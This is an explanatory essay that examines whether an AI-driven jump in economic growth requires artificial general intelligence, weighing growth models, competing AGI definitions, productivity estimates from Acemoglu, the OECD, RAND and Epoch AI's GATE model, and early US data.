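# Does an AI-driven jump in economic growth require artificial general intelligence, and do experts expect AI to produce novel insights soon?

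## The claim and the terms it depends on

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, even as electricity, cars and computers came into use. A number of AI researchers and company heads expect artificial intelligence to multiply the growth rate, perhaps within a few years, but economists tend to be more doubtful. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, starts from this disagreement and says many people in AI expect dramatic change once machines can do most of the cognitive work now done by humans.

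The Economist set out the optimists' case in a 2025 article, "What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?". Optimists argue that machines can raise growth by taking over the production of goods and services, but that growth will explode only if AI also improves technology, which means producing new ideas. They expect those ideas to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the article means AI that outdoes most people at most desk jobs. Company heads were forecasting that AI would soon be able to produce new ideas; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that systems that find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026.

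As a chain of premises, the argument reads:

1. A jump in growth needs machines that replace people in nearly all tasks, research included.
2. Only AGI could replace people that widely.
3. AGI may arrive soon.

So a jump in growth soon depends on AGI soon.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for that conclusion. If growth cannot jump without near-total automation, and near-total automation cannot happen without AGI, then anyone who expects the jump by 2030 has to expect AGI by 2030. Premise 3 makes the conclusion interesting because it suggests that the jump could come soon. But none of the premises guarantees that AGI would bring a jump, so readers who come away expecting fast growth have added that assumption themselves.

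### What counts as a jump

Small differences in yearly growth compound into large differences in output, as simple arithmetic shows.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. At that rate, an economy would grow as much in a decade as it would in about 130 years at 2%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, applied the threshold to gross world product, the output of all countries together, which now grows at roughly 3% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.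 Some theorists instead use the term for growth whose rate keeps rising. Their definition excludes steady 30% growth but includes growth that rises from 2% to 3% to 4% and keeps climbing, even while it is still slow.

World growth has sped up before. On Davidson's figures, it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. The time output took to double fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. Extending the pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades, and one curve that fits the data back to 10,000 BCE has world output reaching infinity by 2047. The early data are rough, and researchers dispute them. The recent data are much better and are evidence against the extrapolation, because growth per person at the technological frontier has held near 2% a year for a century and a half.

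Davidson attributes both trends to a feedback loop that broke. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more people to come up with ideas. In his account, AI could restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more computers even when it no longer turns output into more people.

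A lasting rise in the growth rate also differs from a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose AI made the whole economy 10% more productive over five years and then stopped helping. Growth would be about two percentage points higher for those five years and then return to its old rate, leaving output permanently 10% higher. Economists call this a level effect, and they call a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the distinction becomes less clear when the one-time gain is enormous. In one of their examples, machines cheaply take over 90% of tasks, and output rises a hundredfold, once. That is growth of about 58% a year if spread over ten years, well past the explosive threshold, but about 6% a year if spread over eighty. They trust this calculation less than their other arguments, partly because it assumes machines have unlimited capacity on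 every task they take over.

People who argue about AI and growth do not always mean the same size of increase. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, lists some of the claims: the economist Daron Acemoglu expects perhaps 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next few years, the investment firm ARK Invest calls 7% growth plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could pass 20% under certain conditions. An extra 0.1 points would not require AGI, but it is reasonable to ask whether 20% growth would.

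### Productivity and the automation of tasks

Output can grow because an economy uses more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), or because it produces more with the labour and capital it has. *AI and the Economy* (2026) summarises the historical evidence as showing that sustained growth has come mainly from the second source. Economists measure it with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose output rises by 3% in a year while working hours rise by 0.6% and the capital stock by 3%. If labour counts for two-thirds of the inputs and capital for one-third, inputs grew by 1.4%, and the other 1.6% is TFP growth. Economists mainly want that remainder to measure better technology, but it also includes the effects of everything else they failed to measure.

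To study automation, economists break production down into tasks. Settling an insurance claim, for instance, involves reading the form, checking the policy, inspecting the damaged roof and deciding what to pay. A machine automates one of these tasks when it does the work in a person's place at equal or lower cost. Software might do the reading and checking while a person still inspects the roof. The list of tasks also changes over time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises 2019 work in which Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation pushes workers out of old tasks and raises productivity, while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. What counts as "nearly all tasks" in premise 1 can therefore change. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of mental and physical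 abilities, so a machine with all of those abilities could do both the new tasks and the old ones.

The Economist's distinction between production and research fits these terms fairly well. AI that automates production lets capital do the job of labour, so the economy can add "workers" as fast as it can build them. AI that automates research increases growth by raising TFP.

### Necessary, sufficient, soon

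The best support for the claim that AGI is necessary comes from growth models in which the slowest task limits overall growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti (2026) showed that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link", meaning an essential task that improves slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise interprets theoretical work from 2019 as making full automation the condition for an explosion. However, these results are about explosive growth, while premise 1 is about a jump. A rise in annual growth from 2% to 4% would halve the time it takes for incomes to double and would be the largest economic event in generations. No result of this kind shows that such a rise requires full automation.

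Premise 1 also treats production and research together, while Trammell and Korinek consider them separately. They find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did all the research, because machines that can build more machines multiply in a way that workers do not. Automating research alone has less certain effects in their models. If they are right, the words "research included" make the requirement in Premise 1 too strict.

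Erdil and Besiroglu dispute a different part of the premise, arguing that explosive growth stays plausible even if humans keep some critical roles. Separating level effects from growth effects resolves much of the apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti. A hundredfold one-time gain can push growth past 30% for a decade, even if the long-run rate still depends on the tasks that machines never took over.

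Whether AGI would be sufficient is a separate question. Erdil and Besiroglu report that standard growth models generally do predict explosive growth once AI can replace people across most or all tasks. They still warn against high confidence, citing regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and the possibility that automation spreads slowly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a shift towards expecting explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios, after work with a model called GATE. The explosive growth in GATE comes partly from very large investment, because the model assumes that society invests the optimal amount in AI, which its simulations put at $25 trillion for 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project, the headline commitment at the time, was $500 billion, so the model may not be a forecast of what society will do.

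Even complete automation may fall short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. In a scenario by Korinek and Suh, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adopts for comparison, machines take over all work during a twenty-year period and growth settles at 18% a year. That would be a huge acceleration, with output doubling about every four years. The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who mainly expects AGI to arrive without an economic boom, with growth staying around 5% until AI kills everyone.

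The claim about timing covers both how long AGI will take to arrive and how long it will then take to affect output. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats both intervals as short. *The economic alignment problem* cites his suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. In the paper's version of the Korinek and Suh scenario, growth does not settle at 18% until 2045. Someone could agree with Aschenbrenner about when AGI will arrive and still expect the slower growth path, because factories, power stations and laws may take years to change.

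### What counts as AGI

The argument depends on what AGI means, and definitions differ. The Economist defines it as AI that is better than most people at most desk jobs, which is a fairly low bar. Researchers hold only a small share of desk jobs, so a system could meet it by handling accounts, correspondence, scheduling and routine programming without ever having an original scientific idea, yet the argument relies on AGI to produce such ideas. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition isn't limited to desk jobs, so read literally it includes a good deal of driving, building and nursing.

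Trammell and Korinek use a stricter definition, the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This covers the thinking part of research, but not the physical work of running experiments or most of the work on a building site.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI in more detail as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert in the survey expects such a system by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition requires a high level of skill but leaves two gaps for an economist. First, a system could qualify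 while leaving a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every occupation undone, and those might be the essential ones. Second, a system could qualify while costing four times as much as the person it could replace. Few employers would buy it, so it would not yet have automated those tasks in the ordinary sense.

Much of the disagreement over how good AGI must be is about which percentile of human performance it must match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, on which a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The Economist's standard, a desk worker, is near the competent level, and the Forecasting Research Institute's, a professional, is at the expert level. No level of the Morris scale requires physical ability.

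*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to jobs. It tests whether an AI has the mental range of a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57%, where 100% is AGI. The paper states that the score does not directly predict automation and that it measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore score 100% and we would still know little about its effect on economic growth.

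The choice of definition changes the answer most for physical work. If AGI means cognitive ability only, premise 2 is harder to defend, because premise 1 asks for machines in nearly all tasks and software alone cannot lay bricks or harvest fruit. Optimists reply that AGI would soon design the robots. Trammell and Korinek give this some support, arguing that machines that can do all human work are possible in principle, so faster research brings them closer. But developing the robots would add a stage to the timetable, and nobody knows how long it would last. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow progress in robotics among the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen. They still judge it unlikely to prevent such growth, and estimate that the slowest plausible transition to full automation would take 30 to 40 years.

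AGI could instead be defined to include physical work. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, one of the earliest, leans toward this meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it as AI usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. If AGI must also cover manual work, premise 2 becomes true almost by definition, since a machine that can replace people at nearly everything is AGI. But premise 3 becomes much harder to believe, because AGI soon would mean capable robots soon. The argument looks strongest to a reader who uses the broad meaning in premise 2 and the meaning limited to desk work in premise 3, but switching meanings makes it invalid.

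Premise 2 could also fail under every definition. The task models count tasks, regardless of whether one general system or many specialised ones perform them. Trammell and Korinek therefore base their analysis on "transformative AI", which they define by its effect, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. A large enough collection of narrow machines, none of them generally intelligent, would meet that definition.

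## How much AI adds to growth without AGI

AI that falls short of every definition of AGI can still make some work cheaper. Most estimates of how much those savings add to the whole economy rely on one accounting rule. Under this rule, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the value-weighted share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

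Suppose paperwork makes up 5% of an economy's costs and software makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 1% less, and use the labour and capital it saves to produce about 1% more. Multiplying the share of costs by the percentage saved applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. This works well for small changes, but large savings shift prices and spending, which changes the shares and makes the estimate less reliable.

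### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known use of the rule is Acemoglu's (2025) *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024) break his calculation into four numbers in *AI and Growth*. Tasks that AI could speed up account for 19.9% of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those. Where they use it, they save 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks.

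Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of GDP that AI affects, about 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the saving on total costs, about 15%. Multiplying these two results gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to notice in the growth statistics.

The estimate depends a lot on the inputs. Each row of the table below changes only the inputs it lists and keeps Acemoglu's numbers for the rest.

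| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks are 40% of GDP | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Half of exposed tasks are worth automating | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Labour saving is 40% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| All three changes together | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| All three, with 60% of GDP exposed | 6.8% | 0.68 |

Changing any single input doesn't raise the estimated gain much above 0.1 percentage points a year. But the inputs are multiplied together, so moderately more optimistic values for all of them give an estimate almost ten times as large.

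### Why other estimates are higher

The last row is Aghion and Bunel's own central estimate. They take the 60% from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of rating tasks one by one. The study counts tasks without weighting them by value, so they have to assume that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. They raise the share worth automating to 50% because Acemoglu's 23% reflects the cost of AI at one moment, and computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. Their labour saving is higher because they include a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow. With the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

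They also made an estimate based on earlier technologies instead of tasks. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the effect of computers and the internet in the United States around 2000.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate closer to Acemoglu's. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, keeps the 23% but doubles the exposed share to 40% of GDP. Both economists use the same ratings of tasks, but Arnon counts a task as exposed if AI could do 50% to 90% of it, while Acemoglu excludes those tasks because he reads their score as exactly 50%. Arnon also assumes that the labour saving grows from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and adds an adoption timetable based on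 earlier technologies. On these assumptions, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and the economy is 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI.

*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), applies the rule sector by sector. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity, which is output per worker. The second range is higher because better technology also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more equipment. Comparing one paper's TFP figure with another's labour productivity figure can therefore exaggerate their disagreement.

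The group later widened its range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain, and by 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy. The low estimates assume that firms adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, and the high estimates assume that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

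| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Take-up | Saving | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of GDP | 23% of exposed tasks | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 points (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of tasks | 50% of exposed tasks | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 points (TFP) |
| Arnon | 40% of GDP | 23% of exposed tasks, phased in | 25%, rising to 40%, of labour cost | 0.2 points at the peak (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | 10–30% in farming and building, 50–80% in finance and software | 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% of all costs | 0.4–1.3 points (labour productivity) |

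### Old evidence in new estimates

Much of the evidence behind these figures concerns AI from 2023 or earlier. Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD economists identify exposed tasks using ratings of what 2023 language models could speed up. The trials used to estimate the savings tested tools such as ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early coding assistants. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, rather than language models.

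AI companies have since released several generations of better models, but the estimates barely reflect them. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a March update covering more countries, cites newer research on legal services that found gains between 34% and 140%. It still uses a 30% saving, because experimental results may not carry over to ordinary workplaces, and it still starts from the 2023 ratings. A second measure of exposure makes some adjustment by allowing for extra software built around the models available then, but it isn't based on new tests. In the paper's central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, depending on the country.

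Newer evidence would probably raise the estimates of the exposed share and the savings. It would raise the estimate of take-up less, because hospitals and insurance companies would still have to reorganise to use better models. Acemoglu's 0.07 therefore looks too low as a forecast for the AI of 2026, though there is no good basis yet for saying by how much.

### A faster decade or a lasting acceleration

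On the highest estimates, AI could add substantially to growth without being able to do everything a person can. At the OECD's ratio of labour productivity to TFP, Aghion and Bunel's upper limit of 1.24 points would mean nearly two extra points of labour productivity growth a year. In a rich country growing at 2% per person, that would roughly double growth for a decade. To reach that limit, AI would have to affect over half of all tasks and cut their labour costs by 40% within ten years.

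However, AI would raise output to a higher level but speed up growth only temporarily, because the savings stop growing once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable. Aghion and Bunel expect a temporary boost for this reason, and their historical cases followed the same pattern. US productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year to 2.2% in the computer boom, then fell to 1.0%. Arnon projects a permanent addition to growth of only slightly less than 0.04 percentage points a year, because the sectors that use AI most were already improving faster than the others and come to make up more of the economy.

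These calculations also leave out AI's effect on innovation. Aghion and Bunel count only the automation of goods and services, and say that AI's help in producing ideas could raise growth permanently by an amount they can't estimate. Arnon likewise excludes innovation and new products. The main complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that Acemoglu makes a similar omission, claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while setting aside the most important channels. The complaint is fair about scope, but it doesn't show that the missing channels are large.

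### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, does include research. It compares a "Tool World", where AI consists of specialised systems that only assist people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers completely and something like AGI exists. Both use the same equation for output:

Output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

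K is the stock of capital, A is technology and L is labour. In Tool World, L includes only people, and AI tools make human researchers 10% to 90% more productive, so A grows faster. In Agent World, L also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people, and agents work as researchers too. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From some point between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

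Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing different values for them each time. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The median for Agent World was lower, at 4.6%, because a few runs with extremely fast growth pulled up the average.

Compared with an economy with no AI, annual growth is 4 percentage points higher in Agent World and 0.2 points higher in Tool World. The 3.8-point gap between them is the report's headline figure. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in 2% of the simulations, usually because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

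This gap is weaker evidence that a jump needs AGI than it first appears, because much of it follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He says that the rate of human population growth limits growth in Tool World, and that Agent World removes this limit by definition. Tools in his model also affect output only by helping researchers. A program that lets an accountant finish in half the time adds nothing directly, although the share-times-saving rule would count that saving. So the 0.2 points can't be the total contribution of AI without AGI, and adding Aghion and Bunel's central estimate would more than quadruple it.

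Agent World errs toward overstating the benefits of AI. Sytsma assumes that agents substitute perfectly for people, that firms deploy them without disruption and that they are safe, and he presents the result as an upper bound. He also models only the two extremes, and an economy in which AI replaced people in half of all jobs would lie between them. Within Agent World, growth was far higher only when agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and economies where they made up less than a quarter gained little. This fits the idea that the largest jumps in growth need close to full automation, but it follows from the model's assumptions about research and has never been observed.

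### What US data show so far

AI can raise measured growth before anyone becomes more productive by using it. A new data centre counts as investment, so building it adds to GDP even if its computers sit idle. Suppose a country increases its spending on data centres and chips from 1% of GDP to 1.5% in one year. If domestic firms make everything, the extra spending adds about half a point to growth that year. If half of it goes on imported chips, it adds only a quarter of a point, because GDP excludes imports. If spending then stays at 1.5% of GDP, growth returns to its old rate the next year, so the boost lasts only while investment keeps rising as a share of the economy.

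Labour productivity figures don't fully remove this problem, because data centres increase capital per worker. TFP better measures what people gain by using AI, although it also includes unmeasured factors.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that US labour productivity rose about 1.9 percentage points above its 2015–2019 trend in the roughly two and a half years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That is around 0.7 points a year, which would be a respectable effect for a new technology if AI had caused it. However, the comparison can't separate AI's effect from changes that followed the pandemic, and few firms were using AI intensively for most of the period. Arnon puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points.

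*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence available in early 2026 and concludes that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to tell apart from normal fluctuations. It finds clearer signs of an effect in particular groups. One US study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, but Danish researchers who found a similar decline could not link it to whether firms had adopted AI. Even if AI had reduced the number of junior jobs, that would not show that output per worker had risen.

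Nearly all the estimates imply weak data at this stage. Even the peak contribution Arnon estimates, 0.2 percentage points, is small beside the usual swings in yearly productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the work around separate motors. The US figures therefore can't rule out the OECD's higher projections for the 2030s, but they don't show a lasting acceleration in growth either.

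## What happens when machines replace labour in production

Cheaper paperwork or faster programming temporarily speeds up economic growth. But if machines can do all the work that people do in production, growth theory predicts that the economy could grow simply by building more machines.

Today, an economy can't keep growing just by adding capital such as machines and buildings, because each addition raises output by less than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns. A bakery with four bakers gains a lot from a second oven but almost nothing from a twentieth, because nobody is free to load it. In the equation Sytsma used for RAND, doubling the capital stock while labour and technology stay the same raises output by only 27%, but doubles the amount of capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Once its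 capital is worth five times its yearly output, all the investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and the stock stops growing. Trammell and Korinek explain that rich countries have kept growing because technology has also made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year.

If the twentieth oven came with a robot that could do a baker's work, it would add as much bread as the second. Adding capital would no longer lead to a shortage of labour, because the new machines would also supply labour.

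### Growth from machines alone

The simplest model treats machines and people as interchangeable:

Y = AK + BL

In the equation Y = AK + BL, Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. A is what one unit of machinery produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Machines can multiply much faster than people, so BL eventually becomes too small next to AK to matter, and the equation simplifies to Y = AK.

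Each year the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines and loses a share d of its existing ones. The stock therefore changes by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, and output grows at the same rate because it is a fixed multiple of K:

g = sA − d

The equation no longer includes the size of the machine stock, so growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate. The table shows the result when 5% of machines wear out each year.

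| A | Growth when s = 25% | Growth when s = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 51% |

How much full automation raises growth depends on how productive the machines are. At A = 0.33, a machine takes three years to produce output worth its own cost, and with 25% investment, growth would stay at about today's world rate. At A = 1, it takes one year, and the economy would grow by 20% a year.

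Growth then stays constant unless something else changes. If technology raised A by 2% a year, starting from 1, A would double in 35 years and growth would climb from 20% to 45%. People might save less as they grew richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

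The size of A is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu start from the cost of a digital worker, an AI system that does as much as one person. They assume the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which puts the cost at about $15,000 at the chip prices they used. Growth would then pass 30% if the economy invested at least 20% of its output, even with no improvement in technology. In the simple equation, that corresponds to an A of about 1.5.

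Their higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations a second, raises the cost of a digital worker to $150,000 and lowers A to about 0.3. At the same rate of investment, growth would be about 6%, before subtracting wear. So uncertainty about the brain's computing rate is enough by itself to make the difference between explosive growth and fairly ordinary growth. Falling chip prices would raise growth, and by their estimate prices halve about every two and a half years. But their calculation leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot costs around $100,000. It also ignores the rise in chip prices that so much extra demand could cause.

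Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result with computing power in place of machinery. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. Once an economy has AGI and enough computers, its output grows at the same rate as its computing power, even without other technical progress. By his figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. However, he takes the growth of computing power as given. Capacity grew that fast while computers were a small part of the economy. An economy that ran mainly on computers would have to pay for the expansion out of its own output, which brings back the limits in the equation above.

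### Automating production compared with automating research

The dramatic acceleration in growth that Trammell and Korinek predict can happen even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. It requires only that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other, be above 1. Most evidence suggests it is at or below 1 today.

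Land and natural resources would slow the process, because nobody can build more of them. In Trammell and Korinek's formula for this limit, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't accumulate. With a constant population, that share is now about two-thirds, mostly wages. If machines replaced workers, only the share going to land and resources, about 5%, would remain. Technical progress of 1% a year would then produce annual growth of 20% instead of 1.5%. Unlike in the Y = AK economy, growth would eventually stop if technology stopped improving.

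Automating research alone is less certain to raise growth much, because production would still need workers and new ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out. Trammell and Korinek think a moderate effect on long-run growth is more likely, but automating research could also produce the most explosive growth if each advance speeds up further research enough.

Whether explosive growth needs AI to produce new ideas, as The Economist's optimists claim, therefore depends on how "explosive" is defined. In these models, a growth rate that keeps rising requires better technology, but growth can hold steady at 30% a year without it if the machines are productive enough.

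A jump in growth may not require even near-total automation of production. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, while people still work in restaurants, schools and other consumer services. If the capital stock grew by 20% a year and capital accounted for a third of the inputs to consumer goods, consumption would grow by nearly 7% a year. They set this case aside as an exception because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in the consumer industries. With a lower elasticity, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back.

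Rising wages could also bring about full automation, even if machines never get cheaper. If a robot costs five times as much as the worker it replaces, and its cost stays the same while wages grow by 2% a year, it breaks even after 81 years. This is a reason to expect full automation eventually, though not necessarily soon, as long as somebody can build such machines at some price.

Workers might gain little from the growth that follows. In Restrepo's model, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with computers, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero in most cases, but think wages could rise or fall.

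When they revised their review in September 2025, they saw no sign in the economic data that any of this had started. Capital and labour still complemented each other, and computers were not rapidly taking over a larger share of the capital stock. They add that if automated research set off the acceleration, there could be little warning in these data.

### The GATE model

Most of the results so far describe economies in which machines can already replace people widely. Epoch AI's GATE model follows the transition. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lays out a loop with four steps:

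1. The economy spends money on chips and data centres, and on research that makes hardware cheaper and software more efficient. The model combines these improvements into "effective compute", so software that needs half as many operations counts the same as twice as many chips.
2. Some of that computing power trains larger AI systems, which can do more tasks. Each tenfold increase adds an equal share of tasks. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much computing power as the first noticeable effects, each tenfold step automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.
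3. The rest of the computing power runs digital workers on the automated tasks. Together with people, equipment and land, they produce the economy's output.
4. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary equipment and further AI investment, choosing the path that gives people the most benefit over time. The new investment starts the loop again.

As the loop continues, the economy can buy labour it once had to wait for, and the model approaches the Y = AK case.

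In Epoch AI's default simulation, economic growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated about 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of them. These results are evidence against the claim that a jump in economic growth requires AGI.

The result is surprising because GATE includes bottlenecks. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so a shortage of one task holds back the others. But people also move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which relieves some of the shortage. The formula behind Erdil and Besiroglu's example of a hundredfold gain suggests how much this can matter. If a share f of tasks still needs people, and machines supply unlimited work on the rest, output is multiplied by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ sets how easily tasks replace one another. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65 and f = 0.7, output rises to about two and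 a half times its original level.

That is growth of 20% a year if the change takes five years, but less than 5% a year if it takes twenty. GATE's default run automates tasks very quickly, so the speed of automation probably explains much of its result. Automating the same 30% of tasks more slowly could speed up growth only modestly.

Whether AI that can do 30% of tasks counts as AGI depends on the definition. If desk work makes up half of all tasks, that 30% could be most of the desk work, which is close to The Economist's standard. Such AI would still fall far short of the stricter definitions.

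GATE's planner invests heavily from the start because it knows that full automation is possible and expects enormous returns from it. The growth at 30% automation therefore occurs in an economy that is already investing for full automation. GATE shows that growth could jump before AGI arrives, but the default run doesn't show that it would jump if AI stopped improving at 30% of tasks, or if investors expected it to stop there.

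### Investment and missing limits

The model predicts investment on a scale that is hard to believe. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), reports that spending on computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. It could be worth spending trillions to reach full automation sooner because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would then go to the owners of AI.

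Epoch AI tested two possible reasons why real investors commit so much less. AI companies might invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research, but adding this to the model barely changed initial investment. Investors might also doubt that automation will go beyond 30% of tasks. When the researchers kept the first change and added a 50% chance that automation stops there, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above any observed level. They suggest other explanations, such as fear of regulation or the cost of robots, but say they can't identify the main one.

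They mention the possibility that investors see an error in the model. If so, its growth figures are wrong too, because the growth depends on the investment. If investors are merely slow to recognise the opportunity, fast growth would come later than in the simulations.

A more cautious version of GATE includes both of these changes and also assumes that workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Growth is then 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and passes 30% only around full automation. This supports the claim that explosive growth needs something like AGI, but not the claim that a smaller jump does, because 12% is already about four times the present world rate.

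The technical paper also doesn't explicitly model electricity supply or the capacity of advanced chip factories, and it leaves out possible shortages of training data. It does include rising costs when the economy expands computing power quickly, a limit on the heat that computers can give off, and an optional fixed input such as land. It doesn't distinguish between manual and mental tasks, so in the model software can replace a bricklayer without a robot body. These omissions probably make the modelled growth too fast, but the model also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

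Epoch AI's researchers call GATE's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to be correct. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says the results depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best solution. One of its researchers later wrote, in *How close is AI to taking my job*, that GATE has over forty parameters and extra components that can make it unstable. The 30% and 20% figures are best read as showing that fast growth can come before full automation in a fairly standard model.

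### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds that widespread automation will happen and be followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Since this estimate covers both steps, they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if widespread automation happens. The estimate offers little support for expecting a jump by 2030, because it runs to 2100.

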